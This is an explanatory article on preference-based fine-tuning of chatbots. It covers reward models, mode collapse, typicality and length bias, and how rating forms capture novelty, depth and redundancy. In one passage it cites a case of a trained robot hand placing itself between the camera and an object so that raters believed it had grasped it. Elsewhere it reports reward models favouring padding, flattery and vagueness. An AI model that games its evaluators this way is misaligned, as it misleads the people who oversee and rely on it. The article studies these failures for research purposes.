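# Human feedback on novelty and non-redundancy when fine-tuning dialogue models

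## How ratings train a chatbot, and what novelty, depth and redundancy mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness. They pay people, called raters, to say which of several answers is better, fit a second model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers get high predicted scores. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Raters usually judge overall quality, correctness and safety. They seldom say whether an answer is original, goes past the obvious, or repeats itself.

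A developer can add such questions to the rating form, but three things are unclear in advance. The first is whether raters can score these qualities well enough that a second group would give similar scores and the scores would track what they are meant to measure. The second is how to combine the scores with those for correctness and safety, since a false answer can easily be original. The third is what training on the scores rewards, since a model may be able to raise them by changing only its wording.

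### From ratings to a trained model

In *NOVELTYBENCH*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and eight people, "What's the best car to get in 2023?" The question is a good test case because many answers are defensible and some are plainly wrong.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and the chatbot replies by drawing one answer according to those probabilities. Researchers call this model the policy and write π(y | x) for the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. Before collecting any ratings, developers train the model to predict text from the web and then to imitate example answers. They keep a frozen copy from this stage, called the reference model.

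Developers start by sampling several answers to each prompt for raters to compare. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers per prompt on about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The contractors also rated the answers' overall quality on a scale from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about matters such as made-up facts, sexual content and harmful advice. None of the eleven questions was about originality, depth or repetition.

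Raters can instead score each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, but Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers mostly train on comparisons. Some forms offer eight grades of preference, from strongly favoring one answer to strongly favoring the other, but developers then keep only which answer won. The winning answer may also be a bad one, as when both answers recommend a car that is no longer sold.

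To get from comparisons to something a training algorithm can maximise, developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links the numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. The term for each pair is near zero when the chosen answer scores much higher and grows when the rejected one does. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. The score r depends only on the prompt and one answer, not on what else the chatbot might have replied.

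Developers then train the policy to give answers with high reward. If they did only that, the policy would drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, since the reward model is just a stand-in for the raters. So they subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and maximise

average of r(x, y) over the policy's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference model rarely gave. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

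The best possible policy under this objective has a known form, which Lambert derives:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula shows how training can reduce variety. Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer recommending a Toyota three times as often as one recommending a Mazda. Suppose also that the Toyota answer's reward is 0.5 higher, which by Bradley–Terry means that about 62 raters in 100 prefer it. With β at 0.1, the odds at the optimum are about 445 to 1, up from 3 to 1. With β at 0.5, they are about 8 to 1. Real training stops short of the optimum, but a small majority among raters can still lead the chatbot to give one answer almost every time. If raters tend to prefer familiar text when answers are equally good, which researchers call typicality bias, the usual answer gets the higher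 reward.

Two algorithms are common in this field. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the last formula so that β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) serves as the reward, then widens the gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that score above zero more likely and the rest less likely.

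By 2026, training on preferences is one stage among several. Lambert describes developers who also train models against automatic checks of mathematics and code, and who let other models supply many of the preference labels. Novelty and depth have no such automatic check, so developers train for them in the preference stage. Human preferences are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks and rating instructions that both sides agree on beforehand. Developers therefore benefit from catching a badly worded question about novelty early.

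### Novelty, depth, redundancy and diversity

Zhang and colleagues print five of GPT-4o's answers to the car prompt, and all five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. The eight people, who were the researchers themselves, named eight different cars.

Novelty, or originality, is how far an answer departs from what is usual or already available, relative to a stated comparison set. A Mazda CX-5 is a novel suggestion compared with GPT-4o's five answers, but not compared with a year of car magazines. A rater who isn't given a comparison set has to make one up, probably from whatever they happen to have read. A novel answer also isn't necessarily good in other ways. One of the eight people suggested a 2025 Rivian for a purchase in 2023, which was unusual advice, but the car wasn't available yet.

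Depth is how far an answer goes beyond the obvious into reasons, mechanisms or consequences. GPT-4o's description of the RAV4 Hybrid as "an excellent all-around choice for 2023" has almost no depth. A deeper answer might explain that a hybrid saves the most fuel in stop-and-go traffic, because it recovers energy in braking, and that someone who mostly drives on motorways should expect smaller savings. That answer is also longer, but listing ten more features would add even more length without adding depth.

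Redundancy means repeating content without adding to it. For example, an answer is redundant if it praises the car's reliability in its opening, again in the middle and again in a closing summary.

Diversity is how much a set of answers to the same prompt differ from one another. Measuring it requires deciding when two answers count as the same. Zhang and colleagues propose a test they call functional equivalence, under which two answers are different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same. They then sample k answers, group the equivalent ones, and call the number of groups distinct_k. The eight people would score 8, but GPT-4o's five car answers would score 1 on any ordinary reading, because they make the same recommendation with different opening words. Superficial variety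 means differences like these, which might raise a cruder measure of diversity but don't benefit the user.

The test relies on a guess about the user, and some cases are awkward. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a shopper asks for one place to buy a leather wallet and says they do not need the reasoning. A model the researchers had trained for diversity named the brand Bellroy in two of its four answers, with different reasons each time. Li and colleagues count these two answers as meaningfully distinct, but the second adds little or nothing for a shopper who wanted only a name.

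In the same work, Li and colleagues give each answer in a group a value equal to the share of the other answers it differs from. Their example has four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three and gets 2/3, while the remaining jokes get 1. Li and colleagues call this value diversity, but it measures the novelty of a single answer relative to the other samples. Its average over the group, 5/6 here, is one way to measure diversity.

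### Where repetition occurs and who can see it

A chatbot can repeat itself within one answer, across the turns of a conversation, or across separate answers to the same prompt, possibly given to different users. Raters need to see different text to catch each kind of repetition.

A rater can spot repetition within a single answer by reading that answer alone. If the paragraph about reliability appears three times, the rater can give the answer a lower rating.

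Repetition is harder to catch across turns. If the user goes on to ask about insurance and then about winter tyres, and the chatbot ends every reply with the same reminder to take a test drive, each reply looks fine by itself. Partly for this reason, *What makes a good conversation?* (2019) concluded that evaluation over several turns is essential. Lambert notes that developers normally collect a preference only on the last reply of a conversation. A rater can therefore catch the repeated reminder only by reading the earlier replies. Long conversations also cost more to rate. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out that developers on a fixed budget trade off long conversations against the efficiency and quality of the feedback.

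A rater needs to see the whole set of answers to a prompt to judge redundancy across them. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) show why in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. In their argument, a judge must tell a model's answers from people's answers, and people draw evenly from a pool of good ones. If the judge doesn't know what the model tends to produce, the best strategy is to accept anything in the pool as human. The judge is then wrong half the time, whether the model is perfect or returns the same answer from the pool every time. A chatbot that always recommends the RAV4 would therefore get the same ratings, when each answer is rated on its own, as one that recommends cars in the same proportions as drivers do.

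Hashimoto and colleagues built a measure, HUSE, that combines human ratings with the model's own probabilities. They proved that an ideal judge needs only two numbers to decide whether a human or the model wrote an answer: its probability among human answers and its probability under the model. The model provides the second. To estimate the first, they asked 20 crowdworkers how typical each sentence was and averaged the ratings, which for Reddit comments closely tracked the sentences' real frequency (a correlation of 0.92). They then compared how well a simple classifier could separate human from model text using the ratings alone and using both numbers. They attributed any improvement from adding the model's probabilities to a lack of diversity in the model's text.

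Their experiments varied the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most probable words when it is lowered. For a small-talk model, going from 1.0 to 0.7 raised the score based on human ratings from 0.56 to 0.92, where 1 means that nobody could tell the model from people using the ratings. But the diversity score fell from 1.00 to 0.57, and the combined score fell from 0.56 to 0.49. An evaluator with only the ratings would have reported a large improvement. The argument about the judge still holds despite two limitations. The models were weak by present standards and wrote single sentences, and HUSE needs a model's probabilities, which an outside evaluator of a commercial chatbot often cannot get.

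Casper and colleagues discuss this kind of problem as partial observability, because people cannot give informative feedback on what they do not see. In one case they describe, people rated flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of reaching for the object, because the two looked alike in the images.

Diversity can affect training only if the label records it and the reward depends on the whole set of answers, so showing raters more answers is not enough. In 2022, OpenAI's contractors ranked up to nine answers to a prompt. If seven of the nine had recommended the same car, the ranking would not have recorded the repetition, and the reward model would still have scored each answer alone. Testing has the same gap. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found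 that over 90% judged models on a single answer per prompt.

Whether a chatbot should vary its answers depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues observe that rolls of an imaginary die should differ, while users in medicine or law need consistency. The car question falls somewhere between these cases. One person asked twice will probably name the same car, but a crowd will name many. Before asking raters to reward variety, a developer has to decide whether the chatbot should answer like one person or like a crowd.

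## What ordinary preference ratings already reward

Preference ratings can favor or penalize novelty even when the rating form leaves it out. Raters who pick the better of two answers overall may prefer the more familiar or the longer one, and the reward model learns that preference. A developer who later adds a novelty score may then be working against preferences already in the data.

### Typicality bias

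A fine-tuned chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time, about a coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025; not the NoveltyBench team) use this example in *Verbalized Sampling* to illustrate mode collapse, a trained model's habit of giving nearly the same answer every time when many would do. They attribute much of the problem to the ratings, whereas earlier work mostly blamed the training algorithm. They cite psychological research suggesting that people like what they have met before and judge easily read text to be truer and better. If so, a rater choosing between two equally good jokes will more often choose the familiar one.

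They write the reward as a sum:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and log π_ref is the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives the answer. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it gives common kinds of text high probabilities, and log π_ref roughly measures how typical an answer is. The weight α (alpha) is the extra reward for typicality, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt.

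To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and checked whether the more typical answer still tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They fitted the Bradley–Terry formula with one input, the difference in average log-likelihood per token (a token is a word or word fragment). This gave an α of 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with standard errors of about 0.07. An answer that led by one standard deviation in typicality won about 59% of comparisons. On all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second input, α was a little lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

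They also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often the preferred answer had the higher likelihood under a base model. Across five base models, the share ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence about people because GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, and another has labels of mixed origin. The counts also don't control for correctness, and correct answers may well be likelier.

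The HelpSteer result is better evidence, but answers matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. A correct answer can be rambling or incoherent, and incoherent text is usually improbable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, encountered this problem when they tried to get a small model to write stories that were less predictable but just as good. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable, but one of the four they read contradicted itself about whether a river still existed. Selecting the less predictable stories from ordinary output also turned up broken ones. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and judged the more predictable story better in six. Eight pairs are little evidence about HelpSteer, but they show how a preference for typical text could partly be a sensible preference for coherent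 text.

Length is another possible confound. A model predicts the later words of an answer more easily than the early ones because it has more context, so long answers tend to look more typical per token. For this reason, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, cut answers to a common length before comparing them. The HelpSteer regression had no term for length, so if raters favour longer answers, α will include some of that preference. The bias towards typical text is probably real, but the estimate of 0.57 may be too high.

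### From a small bias to a single answer

Even a small α matters, because training amplifies it. Zhang and colleagues put their reward into the formula for the best possible policy, π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The noise ε(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels against Z(x). The typicality term becomes e^(α · log π_ref / β), which equals π_ref^(α/β). Multiplying that by the π_ref already in the formula gives

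π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · e^(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where ∝ means "proportional to". For equally useful answers the last factor is the same, and only π_ref^γ matters.

Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216 and 0.064, which rescale to about 0.77 and 0.23. At γ = 10, they would be about 0.98 and 0.02. If α is zero, then γ is 1 and the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

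These numbers are only illustrations, because Zhang and colleagues fitted their α to log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, the equivalent weight is 0.57/200, or about 0.003, which at β = 0.1 makes γ only 1.03. A γ this close to 1 can still have a large effect, because answers of this length differ greatly in total probability. With Llama as the base model, raters preferred an answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other at odds of 1.42 to 1. If a reward model learned exactly this preference, fine-tuning to the optimum with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds in favour of the more typical answer by 1.42^10, or about 33.

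The derivation also treats the base model and the reference model as the same. In practice, the reference model has usually already been trained to imitate example answers, so the text it produces most often may not be what raters find most familiar.

### Majorities win even with unbiased raters

The standard objective can produce mode collapse with α at zero. In the earlier example of the Toyota and the Mazda, a majority of 62 raters in 100 was enough, whatever their reasons. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the general rule for two competing answers. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, the optimal policy gives it with probability proportional to

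π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, this raises each side's share of the raters to the tenth power. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that were equally likely to begin with, the chatbot will give that answer 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the amplification is often stronger.

Slocum and colleagues trace the loss of variety to the KL penalty, which combines a cross-entropy term that favours answers likely under the reference model with an entropy term that favours spreading probability over many answers. The penalty's weight, β, multiplies both terms, so a developer who lowers it to let the chatbot learn more from the ratings also weakens the only term that protects variety. Slocum and colleagues therefore gave entropy its own weight. In their comparison, a model trained with DPO repeatedly wrote stories about a doctor with the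 same name and the same relationship to the patient, while putting more weight on entropy produced more varied stories.

Some over-representation of the majority is useful, though. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time, and they note that much of the disagreement is probably noise. If 80% of raters pick the correct answer and the other 20% choose wrongly by mistake, a chatbot should not give the wrong answer a fifth of the time to match them.

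Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, where the policy almost entirely ignores the minority preference. They prove that this can happen even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly, so collecting more or cleaner ratings would not be enough to prevent it. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy term, so that the optimal policy gives each answer with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's reward. This reproduces the raters' split. In practice they had to restrict the method to answers that resemble natural language. The mismatch between policy and reward model, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B, so more than half of it remained in both models.

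Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximising reward can also narrow a policy when several answers tie for best. In their idealised model of training, the update for each answer is its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two answers earn the same above-average reward, the one the model already gives more often gains faster, and its lead keeps growing. This happens only when some other answers earn less, because if every answer earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

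### Telling the explanations apart

Typicality bias and the amplification of majorities are compatible, and γ = 1 + α/β contains both, since α describes the raters and β the algorithm. They suggest different remedies, however. A developer might lower α by changing the rating instructions or the choice of pairs, but would have to change the objective to stop it amplifying every other majority. (The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, prompting for several answers with their probabilities, leaves training alone.)

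One cannot tell from a finished chatbot which cause matters more, because the raters affect the policy only through the reward. If a Toyota answer's reward is 0.5 higher than its rival's, it will displace the rival to the same extent whether raters found it more useful or merely more familiar.

A direct experiment would train two chatbots with the same β and prompts, one on ordinary labels and the other on pairs selected so that, among answers of equal quality and length, the more typical one wins half the time. If the chatbot trained on balanced pairs kept much more of its variety, typicality bias would be the main cause of the collapse. If both collapsed equally, the main cause would be the objective. The existing studies did not make this comparison. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias in the labels but did not train on corrected ones. Slocum and colleagues changed the objective, but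 extra entropy would spread out a policy regardless of what had narrowed it.

The stage at which variety disappears provides indirect evidence. Both explanations concern learning from preferences, so neither predicts a large loss in the earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model imitates example answers. Khoriaty and colleagues studied OLMo-2, an open model with a released copy from every stage, and preregistered the prediction that typicality bias would cause DPO to reduce diversity below its level after SFT. They measured how unlikely the last of ten answers was under a separate model, given the other nine, with a discount for incoherence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the later Olmo 3 along three training paths and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning.

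| Model | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change in final reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, general prompts (Khoriaty and colleagues) | −32% | −9% | −1% | 58% |
| OLMo-2, NoveltyBench prompts (Khoriaty and colleagues) | −23% | −12% | −2% | 63% |
| Olmo 3 Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
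| Olmo 3 RL-Zero (Karouzos and colleagues) | no such stage | no such stage | −7% | 93% |

All the changes are percentages of the base model's diversity, and because the two teams used different measures, their figures are not comparable with each other. Diversity did fall at DPO in OLMo-2, as Khoriaty and colleagues had predicted, but it fell by two to four times as much at SFT. (For the general prompts their text calls the drop at DPO significant while their table gives a p-value of 1.0. The size of the effect suggests that the table is wrong.)

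The Olmo 3 models lost variety at different stages, depending on their training data. The Think version lost most of its variety during SFT, when it learned to imitate about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models. The Instruct version, which started from Think's SFT checkpoint and then learned from a wider range of sources, lost more at DPO. RL-Zero skipped both stages and kept nearly all its variety, so the collapse that Sinha and colleagues derive for idealised training need not happen quickly in practice.

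Other studies give SFT a smaller role. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can leave a model either less or more diverse than the text it is meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

Preference training therefore explains part of the loss, usually the smaller part in the Olmo models. The raters' influence may be larger than the DPO column implies. The examples for Instruct came partly from GPT-4 and similar models that had already been through preference training, so SFT could have passed on an earlier group of raters' preference for typical answers. Not all of the loss is harmful, because some of the missing answers were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues attribute 38% of the loss on one set of programming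 problems to reduced variety among correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of following exact instructions.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested for the bias another way, by having OLMo-2 and a second model, Zephyr, judge pairs of stories at each stage of their training. If training on preference data makes models favour predictable text, the judges should favour predictable stories more after DPO than before any fine-tuning. When the models were asked which story was better, the estimated preference for the predictable one did not rise by even one percentage point in any trained judge, although an increase of up to about five points remains possible for the most uneven pairs. This is some evidence against a strong typicality bias in the data those two models learned from. But a chatbot acting as a judge is not a reward model, and the stories in each pair came from different training stages,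 which made the effect of predictability hard to isolate.

### Length and padding

Ordinary ratings can also reward length, which matters for redundancy because a model can lengthen an answer by repeating itself. People favour long answers more strongly in some datasets than in others. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other feature of the answers, although the survey had not asked people about it. But in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

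Reward models can rely on such features far more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. Vagueness means making many general claims instead of a few specific ones, which is close to the opposite of depth. If a user asks about the benefits of exercise, a vague answer mentions weight, body composition, health and well-being in one sentence, while a specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.

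For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature alone. The model then rewrote the result back to a plain version, so that both answers in the pair contained artifacts of rewriting. Three people compared each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. Four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data, and three commercial chatbots also judged the same pairs.

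The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than 50% of the time, about as often as random choice would. Models preferred the padded answer 60.1% of the time. They chose the list-formatted answer 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so reward models came closest to human preferences on this feature. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's. Elaboration can mislead human raters too, so their majority is an imperfect standard, but here people on the whole mildly disliked the features that the reward models favored.

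The Skywork data seems to be part of the explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The preference labels don't include the reason an answer won. Since jargon is easy to detect and slightly more common in winning answers, a reward model can lower its training error by rewarding jargon itself.

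Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to break the link by adding new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer showed the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with some ordinary comparisons. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

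Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length, the feature closest to redundancy. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not been over-rewarding those two features and the new pairs overcorrected. A developer should therefore measure each bias against human choices before correcting it. The results come from single questions in English, so they don't cover padding that builds up over a conversation.

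Attempts to remove length bias have since overcorrected too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length bias in every reward model it tested, but several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, penalise length and sometimes score a short wrong answer above a correct one. This is a particular risk for a project meant to produce deeper answers, because explaining reasons and consequences takes space. Such a project would need pairs in which the longer answer wins because it explains more, and pairs in which it loses because it is padded.

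## Writing the questions that raters answer

Developers choose whether a question about originality, depth or repetition is about a phrase, an answer, a turn in a conversation, or several answers to the same prompt. They also choose what else the rater sees, what kind of response the form allows, and whom to hire. Four published designs cover most of these options, but none has separate questions for novelty, depth and redundancy.

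### Marking repeated phrases

Raters can highlight the exact words that repeat something. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used this method for answers to factual questions. Each rater read the question, some Wikipedia passages, an answer by a person and an answer by a model. The rater then highlighted every fault in the model's answer, keeping each span as short as possible, and labelled each span irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable or incoherent. For a repetitive span, the rater also had to give the earlier text that it repeated.

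One of their models was asked how much it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia. Two consecutive sentences in its answer gave the total cost of the disaster as about $2 billion. Under these instructions, a rater would highlight the second statement and copy out the first.

Wu and colleagues had raters give only one label to a span with several faults, and irrelevance took priority over repetition. This rule undercounts repetition, because an irrelevant remark made twice is labeled as two irrelevant spans. For training, they also merged irrelevance, repetition and incoherence into one category, since raters could spot all three without consulting the passages. A developer who wants a redundancy score would have to keep these categories separate.

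Two raters seldom highlighted exactly the same words, though they usually agreed on whether a clause contained a fault. Wu and colleagues therefore split the answers at commas, semicolons and sentence ends and labelled each piece. They ignored highlighted spans of fewer than five words, which mostly carried little information or came from very strict raters. Marking the faults in one answer took about six minutes and cost about $1.65. The same raters took about as long to compare four answers to a question in pairs.

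Highlighting works better for flagging redundancy than a lack of depth, because a rater can't highlight a missing explanation. Wu and colleagues handled omissions separately by having raters mark sentences in the source passages that the answer should have used. This works when the source contains everything a good answer needs, but advice and stories rarely have such a source.

Highlighting can also miss faults that are spread over a whole text. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) therefore has raters first read the whole text and decide whether it is "slop", meaning low-quality text that is typically generic, wordy or repetitive. They then highlight the passages responsible and rate how annoying each one is.

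### Rating one reply at a time

LaMDA, a Google chatbot from 2022, is an early example of a model trained on ratings of how interesting its replies were. The *LaMDA* paper (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reuses two questions from the evaluation of an earlier chatbot, Meena: whether a reply made sense, and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second question was included because dull replies usually make sense. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" still scored 70% for making sense.

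As the models improved, these two questions no longer separated good replies from mediocre ones. If someone asks how to throw a ball, the reply that you pick it up and then throw it is sensible and specific. Another answer, which Thoppilan and colleagues describe as deeper and more satisfying, is to hold the ball firmly in both hands, swing your arm down and up again, extend the elbow and let go. To capture the difference, they added a question about whether the reply was interesting.

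The raters worked from these definitions:

- A reply makes sense if it is completely reasonable in context. A reply that is confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong does not.
- A reply is specific if it relates closely to what the other person said. "That's nice" is not a specific reply to someone who loves tennis, because it would fit dozens of other conversations, but a remark about Roger Federer is.
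- A reply is interesting if it would probably catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or if it is insightful, unexpected or witty. A monotonous and predictable reply is not interesting.

Raters who were unsure had to choose the negative answer each time.

Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, each 14 to 30 turns long, for 121,000 turns in all. (A summary table in the paper gives 61,000, perhaps because it counts only LaMDA's side.) Other crowdworkers then judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, answering yes, no or maybe to each question. If a rater did not answer yes to the first question, the form skipped the other two and recorded both as no. If a rater answered yes to the first but not the second, the form recorded the reply as not interesting. Five people rated each reply, and it needed three yeses to count as sensible, specific or interesting.

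Skipping the question about interest when a reply has already failed on sense or accuracy saves time and keeps a nonsensical reply from getting credit for being unexpected. But an original reply with a factual error then gets the same "no" for interest as a dull reply with the same error, so developers can't tell from these labels how often the model is original but wrong. It would be safer to ask every question, or at least to record "not asked" separately from "no".

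The definition of "interesting" is a bigger problem for a project like this one, because it combines several qualities. The longer answer about the ball is insightful but hardly unexpected, while a joke about throwing might be unexpected but have no depth. Both would be rated interesting, so a model trained on this label could improve its score just by joking more. Raters also had no set of responses to compare against when judging whether one was unexpected.

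### Rating each turn of a conversation

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduces ABC-Eval, a method for measuring how often a chatbot does particular things. Raters read a conversation and answer yes or no to whether each of a set of labels applies to each chatbot turn. The 16 labels include faults, such as contradicting itself or ignoring the user, and more neutral behaviour, such as changing the topic. The label closest to depth is "follow-up", for a turn that explores or asks about what the user just said.

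A turn is redundant if it "inappropriately repeats information presented earlier in the dialogue". When the chatbot in the earlier example ends every reply with a reminder to take a test drive, every reminder after the first would probably count. The word "inappropriately" allows useful repetition, such as when the user asks to hear something again, but each rater has to decide which repetition is useful.

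Finch and colleagues first divided their labels among three tasks, with four to nine labels in each. The students who tried this said there were too many labels to keep in mind, and they agreed poorly with one another. The final version has eight tasks with one to four labels each. One task covers redundancy and two kinds of contradiction, in which the chatbot contradicts itself or misstates what the user said earlier. This grouping is sensible because all three labels require the rater to compare the turn with earlier ones.

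The training is more thorough than in most studies. For each task, the researchers picked three conversations and rewrote them by hand to include the cases that raters had got wrong in trials. A new rater labels one of these conversations without seeing the correct labels, then gets a list of their mistakes with an explanation for each. The third conversation is also a test, and to qualify for the redundancy task, a rater must make mistakes on fewer than three of its turns.

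Even the researchers' smaller final set of labels took a median of 15 minutes per conversation. Rating each turn from 1 to 5 on eight qualities took 20 minutes, but rating the whole conversation on the same eight took less than three.

A score for a whole conversation does not show which turn was at fault, and raters may not judge each quality separately. *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression* (Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues, 2025) used 1,600 Japanese conversations of 32 turns, scored from 0 to 10 on twelve statements about qualities such as consistency, enjoyment and trust. A reward model trained on these scores rated dull replies such as "Yes" highly as long as they sounded natural. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the human scores for every quality partly reflected naturalness. Scores for novelty and depth could be distorted in the same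 way if raters give fluent answers high marks for everything.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

For NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers themselves, asking whether a user who had seen one answer would probably benefit from seeing the other. If not, they treated the two as functionally equivalent. The answers came from many different models, responding to both hand-written prompts and real users' requests. Under the guidelines they wrote, differences in style, tone or length alone did not count. They later trained a classifier on the labels to judge new pairs.

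The wording doesn't specify which answer the user reads first, which matters when one answer includes everything in the other. Suppose one answer recommends the RAV4 Hybrid, and another recommends the RAV4 Hybrid for most people and a minivan for large families. A rater who imagines the user reading the shorter answer first would call them different, because the user may still benefit from the longer one. A rater who imagines the opposite order would call them equivalent, because the shorter answer adds nothing. The simplest solution is to ask about both orders. The form should also say what the user wants, as the earlier example of the wallet shopper shows.

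Comparing answers in pairs becomes slow as the number of answers grows, since ten answers make 45 pairs. Raters could instead sort the ten into piles of equivalent answers. This is quicker, but it assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. That assumption can fail when each answer adds a little to the one before.

Raters who see several answers together will not necessarily judge their variety. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), raters saw six answers to each prompt but began by scoring the quality of each one from 1 to 5. The instructions ranked fluency first, relevance second and substance (whether the answer was meaningful, insightful or interesting) third. A fluent, relevant answer with little substance could therefore score well, so the score would be a poor measure of depth.

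### What the rater sees

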